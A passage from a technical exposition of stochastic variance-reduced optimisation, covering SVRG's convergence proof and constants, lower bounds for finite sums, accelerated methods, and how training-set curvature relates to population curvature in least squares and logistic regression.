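To apply this to d_t, let a_i = ∇f_i(w_t) − ∇f_i(w_ERM) and c_i = ∇f_i(s) − ∇f_i(w_ERM). The mean of c_i is ∇R_n(s), so d_t equals a_i minus the deviation of c_i from its mean. Two elementary facts complete the bound: ‖a − b‖² is at most 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖², and the variance of c_i is at most its mean squared length. Together they give

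E‖d_t‖² ≤ 4L [h(w_t) + h(s)].

For plain SGD, the corresponding quantity stays positive at w_ERM, which causes the noise floor. In SVRG it goes to zero as the iterate and the snapshot approach the minimum, so the step size can stay fixed.

### Summing the distances over an inner loop

Fix a snapshot s, and let e_t be the expected squared distance from w_t to w_ERM. Expanding the square after one step gives

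e_{t+1} = e_t − 2 eta E[d_tᵀ(w_t − w_ERM)] + eta² E‖d_t‖².

By unbiasedness, the middle term contains ∇R_n(w_t)ᵀ(w_t − w_ERM) on average, and by convexity of R_n this is at least h(w_t). Inserting the bound on ‖d_t‖² yields

e_{t+1} ≤ e_t − 2 eta (1 − 2L eta) E[h(w_t)] + 4L eta² h(s).

Each step thus brings the parameters closer in proportion to the current error, while a poor snapshot pushes them away.

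Adding these inequalities for t = 0, …, m − 1 cancels all the distances except the first and the last. The last, e_m, is not negative, so dropping it leaves

2 eta (1 − 2L eta) Σ E[h(w_t)] ≤ e_0 + 4L eta² m h(s).

Two substitutions turn this into a statement about snapshots. Because the next snapshot s_new is a random one of the m iterates, the sum on the left equals m E[h(s_new)]. On the right, e_0 is the squared distance from s to w_ERM, and strong convexity bounds it by 2h(s)/mu. The proof uses strong convexity only here. Dividing by 2 eta (1 − 2L eta) m gives E[h(s_new)] ≤ rho h(s), where

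rho = 1/(mu eta (1 − 2L eta) m) + 2L eta/(1 − 2L eta).

If rho is below one, the expected error after k inner loops is at most rho^k times the initial error, which is linear convergence.

The first term of rho comes from the distance between the parameters and the optimum, and a longer loop makes it smaller. The second term comes from the noise caused by the old snapshot. Only a smaller step size reduces it, and the step size must be below 1/(4L) for this term alone to be less than one.

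### The cost in the running example

Lodhi (2026), in *Variance Reduction Note 4*, chooses eta = 1/(10L) and m = 50 kappa. Then 1 − 2L eta = 0.8, the first term of rho is 12.5 kappa/m = 1/4, and the second is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so rho = 1/2.

With L = 100, mu = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the step size is 0.001 and the inner loop has 500,000 steps. Each round evaluates n + 2m = 1.1 million gradients, or 11 passes over the data, and halves the expected error. Gaining one decimal digit of accuracy therefore takes about 37 passes, compared with 18 for the SAG bound, 5 for SAGA and 5,800 for gradient descent. Weissmann works out the same example with 400,000 inner steps and gets almost the same speed, with the expected error multiplied by about 0.94 per pass.

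In general, reaching an error eps takes log_2(h(s_0)/eps) rounds of n + 100 kappa gradients, where s_0 is the first snapshot. The total is of order

(n + kappa) log(1/eps).

Gradient descent needed n kappa log(1/eps) component gradient evaluations. To halve the error, SVRG needs one full pass over the data and a number of stochastic steps of order kappa, so its total is of order (n + kappa) log(1/eps).

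If we drop constants, as we did when comparing gradient descent and SGD, SVRG takes about 15 passes to reach an error of 0.000001, while gradient descent takes 138,000 and SGD takes 100,000. With the theorem's constants, SVRG needs 20 rounds, or 220 passes. The factor of 100 in front of kappa matters even more on harder problems. With mu = 0.0001, kappa is a million and each halving of the error takes 1,001 passes. SVRG then needs about 3,300 passes per decimal digit of accuracy, more than the 2,300 for accelerated gradient descent.

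### Why the constants are pessimistic

Several steps of the proof use looser bounds than necessary. In the example with two quadratics, at w = 0.75 and s = 1, the bound on the mean squared length of d_t is 18.75 (with L = 3), while the true value is 2.31. The proof also drops e_m, and so loses the information about how close the parameters have come to w_ERM by the end of the loop.

The random snapshot also wastes computation. Lodhi points out that an implementation can draw the index of the next snapshot before the loop begins and stop at that iterate, since later steps don't affect the next round. This halves the expected number of inner steps and reduces the expected computation per round from 11 passes to about six, with the same guarantee.

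The theorem also does not cover some loop lengths that work well. No step size makes rho less than one unless m exceeds 16 kappa. In the running example, n is 10 kappa, so the theorem gives no guarantee for m = n. Kovalev, Horváth and Richtárik (2019), in *Don't Jump Through Hoops and Remove Those Loops*, describe m = n as the most common setting in practice. The required loop length also depends on mu, which users often know only roughly.

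Kovalev and colleagues solve both problems by removing the inner loop. At every step, their version replaces the snapshot with the current iterate with a small probability p, typically 1/n. Neither this choice of p nor the step size 1/(6L) depends on mu.

The proof for this version uses strong convexity a second time. Fareed and Lodhi use it to show that ∇R_n(w_t)ᵀ(w_t − w_ERM) is at least h(w_t) plus mu/2 times the squared distance. The distance recursion then starts with (1 − mu eta)e_t instead of e_t, so each step shrinks the distance by a constant factor, apart from the noise. The expected error of the snapshot becomes (1 − p)h(s) + p h(w_t). With eta = 1/(8L), the squared distance plus h(s)/(8Lp) shrinks in expectation by a fraction of at least min{mu eta, p/2} per step. This gives a bound for the last iterate, which the original proof does not.

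Sebbouh, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards closing the gap between the theory and practice of SVRG*, keep the inner loop but start each run of it where the previous one ended. Their snapshot is a weighted average that favours recent iterates. Their theorem holds for any m, although the weights depend on mu. The table gives the guaranteed gradient count for each version in the running example, counting two gradients per step plus the full passes.

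| Analysis | Step size | Steps between full gradients | Passes per decimal digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proof, m = 50 kappa | 1/(10L) | 500,000 | 37 |
| Sebbouh and colleagues, m = n | 1/(6L) | 100,000 | 14 |
| Sebbouh and colleagues, m = 3 kappa | 1/(6L) | 30,000 | 7 |
| Kovalev and colleagues, p = 1/n | 1/(6L) | 100,000 on average | 14 |
| Fareed and Lodhi, p = 1/(4 kappa) | 1/(8L) | 40,000 on average | 8 |

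The first row bounds the training error of the snapshot, and the others bound a combination of the distance to w_ERM and a measure of how far the snapshot is from the solution. Small differences between the first row and the others therefore mean little. But most of the improvement from 37 to seven or eight passes comes from better analysis and a better choice of when to recompute the full gradient, because the corrected step is the same in every row. Sebbouh and colleagues found in experiments that their settings were often faster than those recommended by the original theory.

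### Without strong convexity

If R_n is convex but not strongly convex, the proof still holds up to the summed inequality. Only the bound of e_0 by 2h(s)/mu fails, because parameters with almost the lowest training risk can be far from any minimiser.

Chewi gets around this by keeping e_m instead of dropping it. Each loop starts at the last iterate of the previous one, and the new snapshot is the average of that loop's iterates. With eta = 1/(8L), dividing the summed inequality by eta m gives

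(3/2) E[h(s_new)] + e_m/(eta m) ≤ e_0/(eta m) + ½ h(s).

If the next loop is twice as long, the right-hand side of its bound will be e_m/(2 eta m) + ½ h(s_new), which is at most half of the current one in expectation. The error bound therefore still halves with every loop, but the loops double in length.

The total is of order n log(1/eps) + 1/eps gradients, if the initial error and L times the initial squared distance are of order one. Gradient descent takes n/eps, and SGD takes 1/eps². For n = 100,000 and eps = 0.000001, that is about 24 passes for SVRG, a million for gradient descent and ten million for SGD, again ignoring constants. Convergence is no longer linear, because the 1/eps term dominates as eps shrinks.

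Convexity of the individual losses and smoothness are harder to give up. If some f_i is not convex, phi_i can be negative and the bound on the gradient differences fails. Smoothness alone still bounds the variance of d_t by L²‖w_t − s‖², but this does not relate the variance to the training error. Without smoothness, an example's gradient can jump between two nearby points, so even a recent snapshot may correct it poorly.

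### The origin of the data

The SVRG proof, like those for SAG, SAGA and SDCA, treats the n functions as fixed, wherever they come from. None of its inequalities involves the population risk R or its minimiser w*.

Replacing w_ERM with w* would break the proof, because the average of phi_i equals h(w) only because the gradients ∇f_i(w_ERM) sum to zero, and the gradients at w* generally do not. Replacing R_n with R throughout would repair the proof, but the algorithm would then need the exact gradient ∇R(s), which cannot be computed from a finite sample. Lodhi notes that an approximate snapshot gradient adds an error term that a streaming version of SVRG has to control.

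## Limits on optimisation speed, and the methods that reach them

SAG, SAGA, SDCA and SVRG are all guaranteed to reach accuracy eps within order (n + kappa) log(1/eps) gradients. Lower bounds are theorems on the minimum number of gradients that any algorithm of a given kind needs. For finite sums, accelerated versions of these methods come within constant or logarithmic factors of the lower bounds, so there is little room for faster methods.

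### Why the 1/k limit does not apply

Agarwal and Bottou (2014), in *A Lower Bound for the Optimization of Finite Sums*, trace the 1/k limit on stochastic methods to a theorem of Nemirovski and Yudin. The limit does not apply to finite-sum methods, which can identify the example each gradient came from and return to it.

An algorithm can need far more queries when it doesn't know which example each gradient comes from. Let f_i(w) = ½(w − z_i)², where each z_i is 0 or 1, so that the minimiser is the fraction of ones. An algorithm that receives gradients from random, unidentified examples can only estimate this fraction from a random sample. If the fraction is near one half, the expected squared error after k draws is about 1/(4k). With n = 100,000, telling 50,000 ones from 50,001 takes on the order of n² draws, or 10 billion. An algorithm that can request each example in turn has the exact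 answer after 100,000 queries. Woodworth and Srebro (2016), in *Tight Complexity Bounds for Optimizing Composite Objectives*, credit Shalev-Shwartz with the general observation that optimising well takes order n² queries when the algorithm does not know the examples' identities.

Lower bounds for finite sums therefore use a different model, in which the algorithm picks an example i and parameters w and receives f_i(w) and ∇f_i(w). The bounds are on the number of these queries.

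### A problem that is hard for every method

The standard hard problem starts from a single quadratic function that links each coordinate of w only to its neighbours. At w = 0, only the first coordinate of the gradient is non-zero. After a step along it, the next gradient also involves the second coordinate, and so on, so each query lets at most one more coordinate of w become non-zero. The minimiser is (q, q², q³, …) with q = (√kappa − 1)/(√kappa + 1). None of its coordinates is zero, so after t queries the squared distance to it is still at least q^(2t) times the initial squared distance.

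For a finite sum, Agarwal and Bottou give each example its own chain on its own block of coordinates. A query to one example reveals nothing about the other blocks, so the algorithm has to solve n separate problems. Each of them is easier than a single chain with condition number kappa, because averaging divides the chain's curvature by n but leaves the regulariser at full strength. The condition number within a block is

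kappa_b = 1 + (kappa − 1)/n.

If kappa is at least of order n, each chain takes about √kappa_b log(1/eps) queries. Multiplying by n gives a total of order

(n + √(n kappa)) log(1/eps).

When kappa is smaller than n, one query almost solves a chain. In the running example, kappa_b is 1.1, and one query per example could in principle reduce the squared distance by a factor of nearly 1,800. An algorithm that draws examples at random cannot do this, because one pass of random draws misses about 37 per cent of the examples and makes no progress on their chains.

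Lan and Zhou (2015), in *An optimal randomized incremental gradient method*, turned this into a lower bound. Apart from a constant factor, the expected squared distance cannot shrink faster than by a factor of exp(−(1 − q²)) per pass, where q is now computed from kappa_b. This limit is 0.37 in the running example and 0.72 when kappa = 100n. The proved factors in the running example were 0.8825 for SAG and 0.635 for SAGA, so a better proof or a better method of the same type could reduce the number of passes by at most a factor of about eight relative to the SAG guarantee and about two relative to the SAGA guarantee.

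### Which algorithms the bounds cover

Agarwal and Bottou first stated their bound for all algorithms, but an erratum restricts it to deterministic ones, so it does not cover SAG and its relatives, which are randomised. In their proof, they choose the functions in response to the algorithm's queries, which requires those queries to be predictable.

Lan and Zhou's bound covers randomised methods that satisfy the span condition. Such a method draws examples independently from a fixed distribution, and each new iterate is the starting point plus a combination of the gradients the method has received so far. SAG and SAGA fit this description, but SVRG does not, because it also computes full gradients.

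Woodworth and Srebro dropped the span condition. Their lower bound of order n + √(n kappa) log(1/eps) holds for any randomised algorithm, even one that can make prox queries, which return the exact minimiser of f_i(u) + (beta/2)‖u − w‖². The bound therefore covers SDCA. A single prox query can solve a chain that lies within one function, so they split each chain between two functions, with alternate links in each. The algorithm then has to keep switching between the two. The theorem requires kappa to exceed 161n, so it does not cover the running example, or even kappa = 100n.

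The proven limit for deterministic algorithms is much higher, of order n√kappa log(1/eps). An adversary can hide each new link in half of the functions, choosing those the algorithm has not yet queried, so each link takes about n/2 queries to find. Random queries would find it in two attempts on average. Accelerated gradient descent matches this limit, so no deterministic method can improve on it by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

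All these constructions need many parameters. With one block per example, the dimension exceeds n. The bounds therefore do not rule out faster methods for problems with few parameters. For instance, conjugate gradient solves a quadratic problem with d parameters exactly in at most d steps.

### Accelerated methods

The lower bound contains √(n kappa) where the guarantees for the basic methods contain kappa. Since √(n kappa) lies between n and kappa, a method that matches the lower bound improves on these guarantees only if kappa is larger than n.

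Lin, Mairal and Harchaoui (2015), in *A Universal Catalyst for First-Order Optimization*, describe a scheme that can accelerate SAG, SAGA, SDCA or SVRG without changing its inner workings. It repeats two operations:

1. Approximately minimise R_n(w) + (rho/2)‖w − v‖² with the chosen method.
2. Extrapolate from the last two solutions to obtain the next centre v, as in Nesterov's method.

The added term lowers the condition number to (L + rho)/(mu + rho). Suppose n = 100,000, L = 100 and mu = 0.00001, so that kappa = 100n. With rho = L/n = 0.001, the condition number falls from 10 million to about 99,000, and a method such as SVRG can solve each auxiliary problem with on the order of n gradients, up to logarithmic factors. Without extrapolation, reducing the error by a constant factor would take on the order of rho/mu = 100 auxiliary problems, which is no better than running SVRG directly.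 Extrapolation reduces this to about 10, the square root of 100.

Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang had already used a similar construction for SDCA in *Accelerated Proximal Stochastic Dual Coordinate Ascent for Regularized Loss Minimization* (2013). The general scheme has an extra factor of log(1/eps), because the auxiliary solutions must become more accurate during the run. Allen-Zhu's *Katyusha* (2016) avoids this factor by building the extrapolation into SVRG. Ordinary extrapolation moves the parameters away from the snapshot, which makes the SVRG correction less accurate. Katyusha compensates by computing each stochastic gradient at a weighted average that includes the snapshot, which pulls the parameters back towards it.

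Lan and Zhou's accelerated method stores past gradients and computes one new gradient per step. Its guarantee has explicit constants, so we can compare it directly with their lower bound. The table gives the number of passes over the data needed for each decimal digit of accuracy when n = 100,000.

| Method or limit | kappa = 10,000 | kappa = 100n |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated gradient descent | 230 | 7,300 |
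| SAGA | 5 | 465 |
| Lan and Zhou's method | 3 | 47 |
| Lower bound under the span condition | 2.3 | 7 |

In the running example, acceleration barely helps. Without constants, n + kappa is 1.1n and n + √(n kappa) is 1.3n, so the advantage of three passes over five comes from the constants in the proofs. When kappa = 100n, they are 101n and 11n, and acceleration also cuts the proved number of passes by a factor of about ten. The remaining gap between 47 and 7 is a factor that does not grow with n or kappa.

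### When n is much larger than kappa

Lan and Zhou's bound contains n log(1/eps), whereas Woodworth and Srebro's contains only n. In *Breaking the Span Assumption Yields Fast Finite-Sum Minimization*, Hannah, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed that this difference is partly real, because SVRG can beat the limit for span methods when n is much larger than kappa. They report that researchers had attributed the difference to a weakness in the proofs.

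On the hard problem, the reason is that a full gradient advances all n chains, including those that random draws would miss. The convergence proof for SVRG offers a more general explanation. For small step sizes, its error factor per round is roughly

1/(mu eta m) + 2L eta.

If the inner loop is much longer than kappa, eta can be far below 1/L, and both terms become small at once. Hannah and colleagues choose m = n + 121 kappa and eta = √(kappa/m)/(2L), and prove a factor of at most 10/√(121 + n/kappa). The total is then of order

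n + kappa + (n/(1 + log(n/kappa)) + kappa) log(1/eps),

so for large n/kappa the speed-up is logarithmic. They also prove a matching lower bound for methods that fix their step sizes and sampling rules in advance. SDCA cannot share in the speed-up, since they construct problems on which it needs order n log(1/eps) steps.

However, the constants are large. For the running example, where n/kappa is 10, the theorem guarantees one decimal digit per 460 passes or so, counting two gradients per inner step. When n/kappa is 10,000, it guarantees a digit every three passes, still above the span limit of 2.3. The guarantee drops below that limit only at higher ratios, reaching 1.5 passes per digit when n/kappa is a million.

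The regularisation strength, lambda, determines which regime applies. With feature vectors of norm up to 20, logistic regression has kappa of about 100/lambda, so n exceeds kappa when lambda is larger than 100/n.

- **lambda proportional to 1/√n.** Here kappa grows like √n, and n/kappa grows without limit. Hannah and colleagues cite work in which kappa = √n is a nearly optimal choice for learning. For the 149.6 million examples of the KDD Cup 2012 advertising data, this choice would make n/kappa about 12,000.
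- **lambda proportional to 1/n.** The ratio stays fixed, so neither acceleration nor the modified SVRG improves the rate by more than a constant factor.
- **lambda much smaller than 1/n.** Now kappa is much larger than n, and accelerated methods have the best guarantees.

If kappa = n^b and the target error is 1/n^a, with a and b both between 0 and 1, the modified SVRG needs order n gradients, so the number of passes over the data does not grow with n. Span methods need order n log n gradients.

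### Results from 2026

For strongly convex sums, Chewi still gives Woodworth and Srebro's result as the nearly matching lower bound. Researchers have narrowed the gap further for sums that are convex but not strongly convex. The lower bound there is of order n + √(n/eps) gradients, and *Near-Optimal Second-Order Convex Finite-Sum Optimization under Individual Smoothness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods now need order n log log n + √(n/eps). For n = 100,000 and eps = 0.000001, ignoring constants, the lower bound is 4.2 passes, the best methods take 5.6, and accelerated SVRG takes 17.

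In *LongTails*, Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for better bounds across optimisation and checked every proof in the formal language Lean. They obtained more than 100 new results. The finite-sum result they highlight replaces strong convexity with a weaker condition and improves on earlier bounds when the gradients of the individual losses are very similar.

Other recent work also changes the assumptions. *Descending Everest, Part II* (2026) proves lower bounds for losses whose curvature can grow with their gradient. Zhang and colleagues let algorithms query second derivatives as well as gradients, which reduces the number of queries needed to order n + n^(5/7) eps^(−2/7), up to logarithms. They proved the lower bound, and the AI model ChatGPT 6 Astra found the method that matches it.

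### Worst-case limits and real data

A method that is optimal in the worst case is not necessarily the fastest on actual data. Agarwal and Bottou illustrate this with regularised least squares on independent random examples. The loss on one example is flat in every direction except that of its feature vector, so only the regulariser guarantees that it is strongly convex. The average loss can curve upwards in all directions, because the feature vectors point in different directions.

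Suppose again that L = 100, lambda = 0.00001 and n = 100,000, and that the data add a curvature of at least 0.01 in every direction. The guarantee for accelerated SDCA includes only the curvature from lambda, so it is still about 11 passes to reduce the error by a constant factor, ignoring constants. SAG adapts to the curvature of the average, so its guarantee is about 1.1 passes, ten times fewer, although accelerated SDCA has the better worst-case bound.

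## Whether the training problem has the curvature of the true problem

Le Roux and colleagues warned that SAG's linear rate on the training loss does not carry over to the test loss, where they thought a linear rate unlikely. The 1/k limit on methods that use only unbiased gradients still applies to new data, so they expected SAG to improve the constant at best.

SAG, SVRG and SDCA can still be good learning algorithms if they find w_ERM with little computation and w_ERM predicts well. In *Competing with the Empirical Risk Minimizer in a Single Pass*, Frostig, Ge and colleagues (2014) point out two gaps in this argument. The algorithms' speed depends on the condition number of R_n, so a proof has to relate that number to the condition number of R. The proof also has to relate the optimisation error to the excess risk. Frostig and colleagues conjecture that a somewhat involved analysis could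 close both gaps, but their own single-pass algorithm avoids them.

The mu in the convergence theorems is a property of the training set. Even if R curves strongly in every direction, a small or unlucky sample can make R_n nearly flat in some directions, which raises the condition number and slows the algorithms.

### Least squares

Take the squared loss f_i(w) = ½(x_iᵀw − y_i)², without a regulariser. In the direction of a unit vector u, the training risk has curvature

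(1/n) Σ (x_iᵀu)² = uᵀSigma_n u, where Sigma_n = (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ.

For features with mean zero, Sigma_n is the sample covariance matrix. The population risk has curvature uᵀSigma u in direction u, where Sigma is the expected value of xxᵀ. The constant mu is the lowest curvature over all directions, which is the smallest eigenvalue of Sigma_n for the training problem and of Sigma for the true one. Neither matrix depends on w or on the labels. The constant L is the largest ‖x_i‖².

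In any direction fixed in advance, the training curvature equals the true curvature on average. But the smallest eigenvalue of Sigma_n is the curvature in whichever direction is flattest in the sample, so its expected value is at most the smallest eigenvalue of Sigma. *On the overestimation of the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix* (2017) shows that in high dimension this underestimate becomes almost certain if many population eigenvalues lie close to the smallest.

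A matrix concentration inequality limits how large the discrepancy can be in all directions at once. Let d be the number of features, and suppose that xᵀSigma⁻¹x ≤ K for every possible example. The version in the proof by Frostig and colleagues implies that, with probability at least 1 − 1/n^p,

|uᵀSigma_n u / uᵀSigma u − 1| ≤ c √(K p log(dn)/n) for every u,

where c is a universal constant and n is large enough for the right-hand side to be small. The training curvature is therefore within a factor of two of the true curvature once n is of order K log(dn).

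The average of xᵀSigma⁻¹x is exactly d, so K is at least d. K is also at most the population value of kappa, which is L divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Sigma. So a sample somewhat larger than kappa has reliable curvature, and is also large enough that n dominates the running time of SAG and SVRG.

The logarithm can matter. Suppose each example has a single non-zero feature, equal to 10, in one of 100 equally likely positions. Then Sigma is the identity matrix and kappa is 100. A sample of 200 examples misses about 13 of the 100 features, and R_n is flat in those directions. With 1,000 examples, the chance of missing at least one feature is about 0.4 per cent. Rare words in news stories cause the same problem when the sample doesn't contain them.

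The guarantee can never be certain. For any features with Sigma equal to the identity and d at least 2, *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) shows that the smallest sample eigenvalue falls below t with probability at least (0.025t)^(n/2). For n = 200 and t = 0.1, this lower bound is about 10⁻²⁶⁰, which is too small to matter in practice. But even very rare failures can matter in proofs about expected loss if the loss is unbounded when they occur. Frostig and colleagues therefore restrict the unregularised ERM to a bounded set in their upper bound.

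### One hundred Gaussian features

With 100 independent Gaussian features of variance 1, every population eigenvalue is 1. When the number of features d and the number of examples n are both large, the sample eigenvalues spread from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². For d = 100 and n = 200, that range is about 0.09 to 2.9.

The table shows the effect on SAG. The values of L are typical maxima of ‖x_i‖², which has mean 100 and standard deviation 14. The last two rows use the guarantee of Schmidt and colleagues for eta = 1/(16L), which requires only the average loss to be strongly convex.

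| | n = 200 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sample eigenvalue | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Largest sample eigenvalue | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.21 |
| L (also kappa if mu were 1) | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| kappa of the training problem | 1,600 | 320 | 200 |
| Passes per decimal digit if mu were 1 | 26 | 18 | 18 |
| Passes per decimal digit on the training problem | 300 | 18 | 18 |

At n = 200, the training problem has about one-twelfth of the true curvature, so the guaranteed number of passes is about twelve times higher. At n = 1,000, the training curvature is still less than half the true value, but this no longer affects the guarantee because n is more than twice kappa. The training curvature comes within a factor of two of the true value at about 12 examples per feature.

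Most of kappa in this example comes from L, which more data do not reduce. Gradient descent depends on the average loss, which is much smoother than the individual losses. Its condition number is 34 at n = 200, which guarantees a digit of accuracy about every 77 passes, and 1.5 at n = 10,000, which guarantees one about every two passes. Both guarantees are better than those for SAG. However, the features in this example have equal variances and no correlation, which is the best case for gradient descent. Unequal population eigenvalues would raise its condition number even with unlimited data.

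With heavy-tailed features, one extreme example is enough to raise L, but very large entries do little to lower mu. For independent, identically distributed entries, *Phase transition for the smallest eigenvalue of covariance matrices* (2023) reports that the smallest eigenvalue converges to the same limit as in the Gaussian case, provided only that the entries have mean 0 and variance 1.

### Logistic regression

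In logistic regression without the regulariser, the curvature of R_n at w in the direction u is

(1/n) Σ p_i (1 − p_i)(x_iᵀu)²,

where p_i = 1/(1 + exp(−x_iᵀw)) is the predicted probability that y_i = 1. The weight p_i(1 − p_i) is 1/4 when the score x_iᵀw is zero, 0.0066 when it is 5 and 0.000045 when it is 10. Examples that the classifier is confident about therefore contribute almost no curvature.

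This effect persists even with unlimited data. With independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the population risk has curvature 1/4 in every direction at w = 0. At a w of length 10, the curvature is about 0.039 in directions perpendicular to w and 0.0012 along w. If an algorithm starts at zero and ends at this w, the lowest curvature falls by a factor of about 200 between the two points.

A concentration bound at a single w is therefore not enough, since the algorithm moves and nobody knows w_ERM in advance. Frostig and colleagues extend the bound to a ball around w*. They measure curvature relative to that of R at w*, and distance on the corresponding scale. If M limits how fast the curvature of a single loss changes with w, the relative error of the training curvature at w is at most

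M‖w − w*‖ + c √(K p log(dn)/n),

where K now bounds the relative curvature of a single loss at w*. In a ball of radius 1/(10M), the distance term is at most 1/10, and a large enough n makes the sampling term equally small. The training curvature is then within a factor of two of the true curvature at w* throughout the ball.

The proof still has to show that w_ERM lies in this ball. The gradient of R_n at w* is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so it is small when n is large. The curvature inside the ball then makes R_n higher everywhere on the boundary than at w*, so by convexity its minimiser is inside.

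This covers the end of an optimisation run but may not cover its beginning, because the starting point may lie outside the ball. The convergence theorems for SAG and SVRG assume a single mu that holds over the whole space. Unregularised logistic regression has no such mu, because its curvature tends to zero far from the origin.

The amount of data the local argument requires depends on the features and on how predictable the labels are. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) determines this amount up to constants for independent Gaussian features of variance 1 and labels that follow a logistic model. Let B be the larger of e and the length of w*. If n is at least a constant times B(d + t), then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) the ERM exists and has excess risk of order (d + t)/n. If n is below a smaller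 constant times B(d + t), with d at least 70 and t at least 1, the ERM exists with probability at most 1 − e^(−t). The proof of the positive result relies on a lower bound on the training curvature throughout a neighbourhood of w*.

Light-tailed features alone do not guarantee this moderate dependence on B. If every feature is 1 or −1 and w* has a single non-zero weight of 10, every score at w* is 10 or −10. The curvature there is 0.000045 in every direction, compared with 0.0012 in the worst direction for Gaussian features. Chardon and colleagues note that an exponential dependence on B is unavoidable if light tails are the only assumption. Their more general results add conditions on how often scores fall close to zero.

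The ERM does not exist when a linear classifier gets every training label right, because doubling the classifier's weights always lowers the loss. R_n then flattens out as the weights grow and has no minimiser. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) find the threshold for Gaussian features when d and n grow in proportion. If the labels are fair coin tosses, the ERM exists with probability tending to one when d/n is below 1/2, and with probability tending to zero when it is above 1/2. A problem with 100 features and 200 examples is exactly at the threshold. Unequal classes and labels that depend on the features both lower the threshold. If 90 per cent of the labels are positive and unrelated to the features, it is 0.255, or about four examples per feature.

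### More features than examples

If d exceeds n, R_n can't be strongly convex without a regulariser, even in least squares. Each example adds curvature in only one direction, so at least d − n perpendicular directions remain flat. The version of RCV1 with 20,242 stories and 47,236 features has at least 26,994 flat directions. The population risk may still curve in every direction, but a concentration bound can't recover that curvature from the sample.

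The regulariser (lambda/2)‖w‖² solves the computational problem by raising every eigenvalue of both Sigma_n and Sigma by lambda. For 200 Gaussian examples and lambda = 1, the smallest eigenvalue is 1.09 in training and 2 in the population. The population value is therefore less than twice the training value, compared with 12 times without the regulariser. The training kappa falls from 1,600 to about 130.

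Adding a regularisation term also changes the minimiser. In this example, the minimiser of the regularised population risk is w*/(1 + lambda), so lambda = 1 halves every weight. With lambda = 0.1, the weights shrink by 9 per cent, but the training curvature is about a sixth of the population value. Qu, Li and Xu (2016), in *Linear Convergence of SVRG in Statistical Estimation*, object to adding such a term merely to speed up the algorithm, because it makes the model worse at recovering sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero.

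For logistic regression, Frostig and colleagues set mu = lambda, which ignores any curvature from the data. A concentration bound could justify a larger value, but it may need more data than are available. In the running example, n is ten times kappa, while log(dn) is about 22 for a vocabulary of 47,000 words, so the bound is useful only if K is well below kappa.

### Restricted strong convexity

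The alternative is to ask for curvature only in the directions that the algorithm needs. Agarwal, Negahban and Wainwright (2011), in *Fast global convergence of gradient methods for high-dimensional statistical recovery*, develop this idea for problems in which w* has some simple structure, such as only s non-zero weights. For sparse weights, their condition is

R_n(v) ≥ R_n(w) + ∇R_n(w)ᵀ(v − w) + (gamma/2)‖v − w‖² − tau‖v − w‖₁²,

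where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. With tau = 0, this is ordinary strong convexity. In least squares with Gaussian features, tau is of order (log d)/n.

The subtracted term is small for sparse differences and large for dense ones. If v − w has s non-zero entries, ‖v − w‖₁² is at most s‖v − w‖², so the condition guarantees positive curvature when s tau is less than gamma/2. If all d entries of v − w have equal size, the factor is d instead of s, and the condition allows the function to be flat. Flat directions must exist when d exceeds n, so they are harmless as long as the algorithm avoids them.

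An l1 constraint or penalty on the weights, as in the Lasso, keeps the algorithm close to sparse directions. With w_ERM now the minimiser under a suitably chosen constraint, Agarwal and colleagues prove that full projected gradient descent satisfies

‖w_k − w_ERM‖² ≤ r^k‖w_0 − w_ERM‖² + C (s log d/n)‖w_ERM − w*‖²,

with r below one, if n is at least of order s log d. Convergence is linear until the algorithm is much closer to w_ERM than w_ERM is to w*. The theorem guarantees nothing beyond that point, but further progress towards w_ERM would hardly bring the weights closer to w*.

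In their simulations with 2,500 examples (n) and 5,000 to 20,000 features (d), the error fell geometrically from the first iterations. It fell more slowly for larger d, but the error curves for different d nearly coincided when n grew in proportion to s log d, as the theory predicts. For logistic regression, the condition holds only within a bounded region, because the curvature still approaches zero at large scores.

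Qu and colleagues extend the idea to SVRG and show that it needs at most on the order of (n + L/mu_r) log(1/eps) gradients, for eps above a similar statistical tolerance. For the Lasso with Gaussian features, the restricted curvature mu_r is half the smallest eigenvalue of Sigma, minus a term of order s log d/n. The speed of an algorithm that runs only on the training set thus depends on the curvature of the population, even though the smallest eigenvalue of Sigma_n is zero.

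The theorem's constants are far from practical. To illustrate it, Qu and colleagues require 64 s log d/n to be at most 1/4. With d = 5,000 features and s = 50 non-zero weights, that takes about 109,000 examples, far more than the number of features. In their experiment with the same d and s, SVRG converged geometrically with only 2,500 examples. It was slower with 100 non-zero weights, as the theory predicts. SAG performed about as well as SVRG, although Qu and colleagues knew of no proof that SAG converges linearly in this setting.

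## How accurately the training loss must be minimised

SAG, SVRG and SDCA can make the optimisation error as small as the user likes, so the user has to decide when to stop. Extra passes achieve little once the optimisation error is small compared with the error that comes from having only n examples. Several theorems estimate when this happens for any parameters w_out with nearly minimal training risk, whatever algorithm found them. Let e = R_n(w_out) − R_n(w_ERM) be the optimisation error of w_out.

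### Uniform convergence

The classical approach bounds the difference between training risk and population risk for all allowed parameters at once. If |R(w) − R_n(w)| is at most V for every w, then

R(w_out) − R(w*) ≤ R_n(w_out) − R_n(w*) + 2V ≤ e + 2V.

V bounds the difference everywhere, so the bound holds at w_out even though w_out depends on the sample. An optimisation error of the same order as V is therefore small enough.

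In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet take V to be of order √(d/n) on average for linear models with d parameters and bounded data. For the version of RCV1 with 20,242 stories and 47,236 features, √(d/n) is about 1.5. This is larger than the logistic loss of a classifier with all weights zero, which is log 2, or 0.69, so the bound is useless for this dataset. Reducing √(d/n) to 0.1 would require 4.7 million stories.

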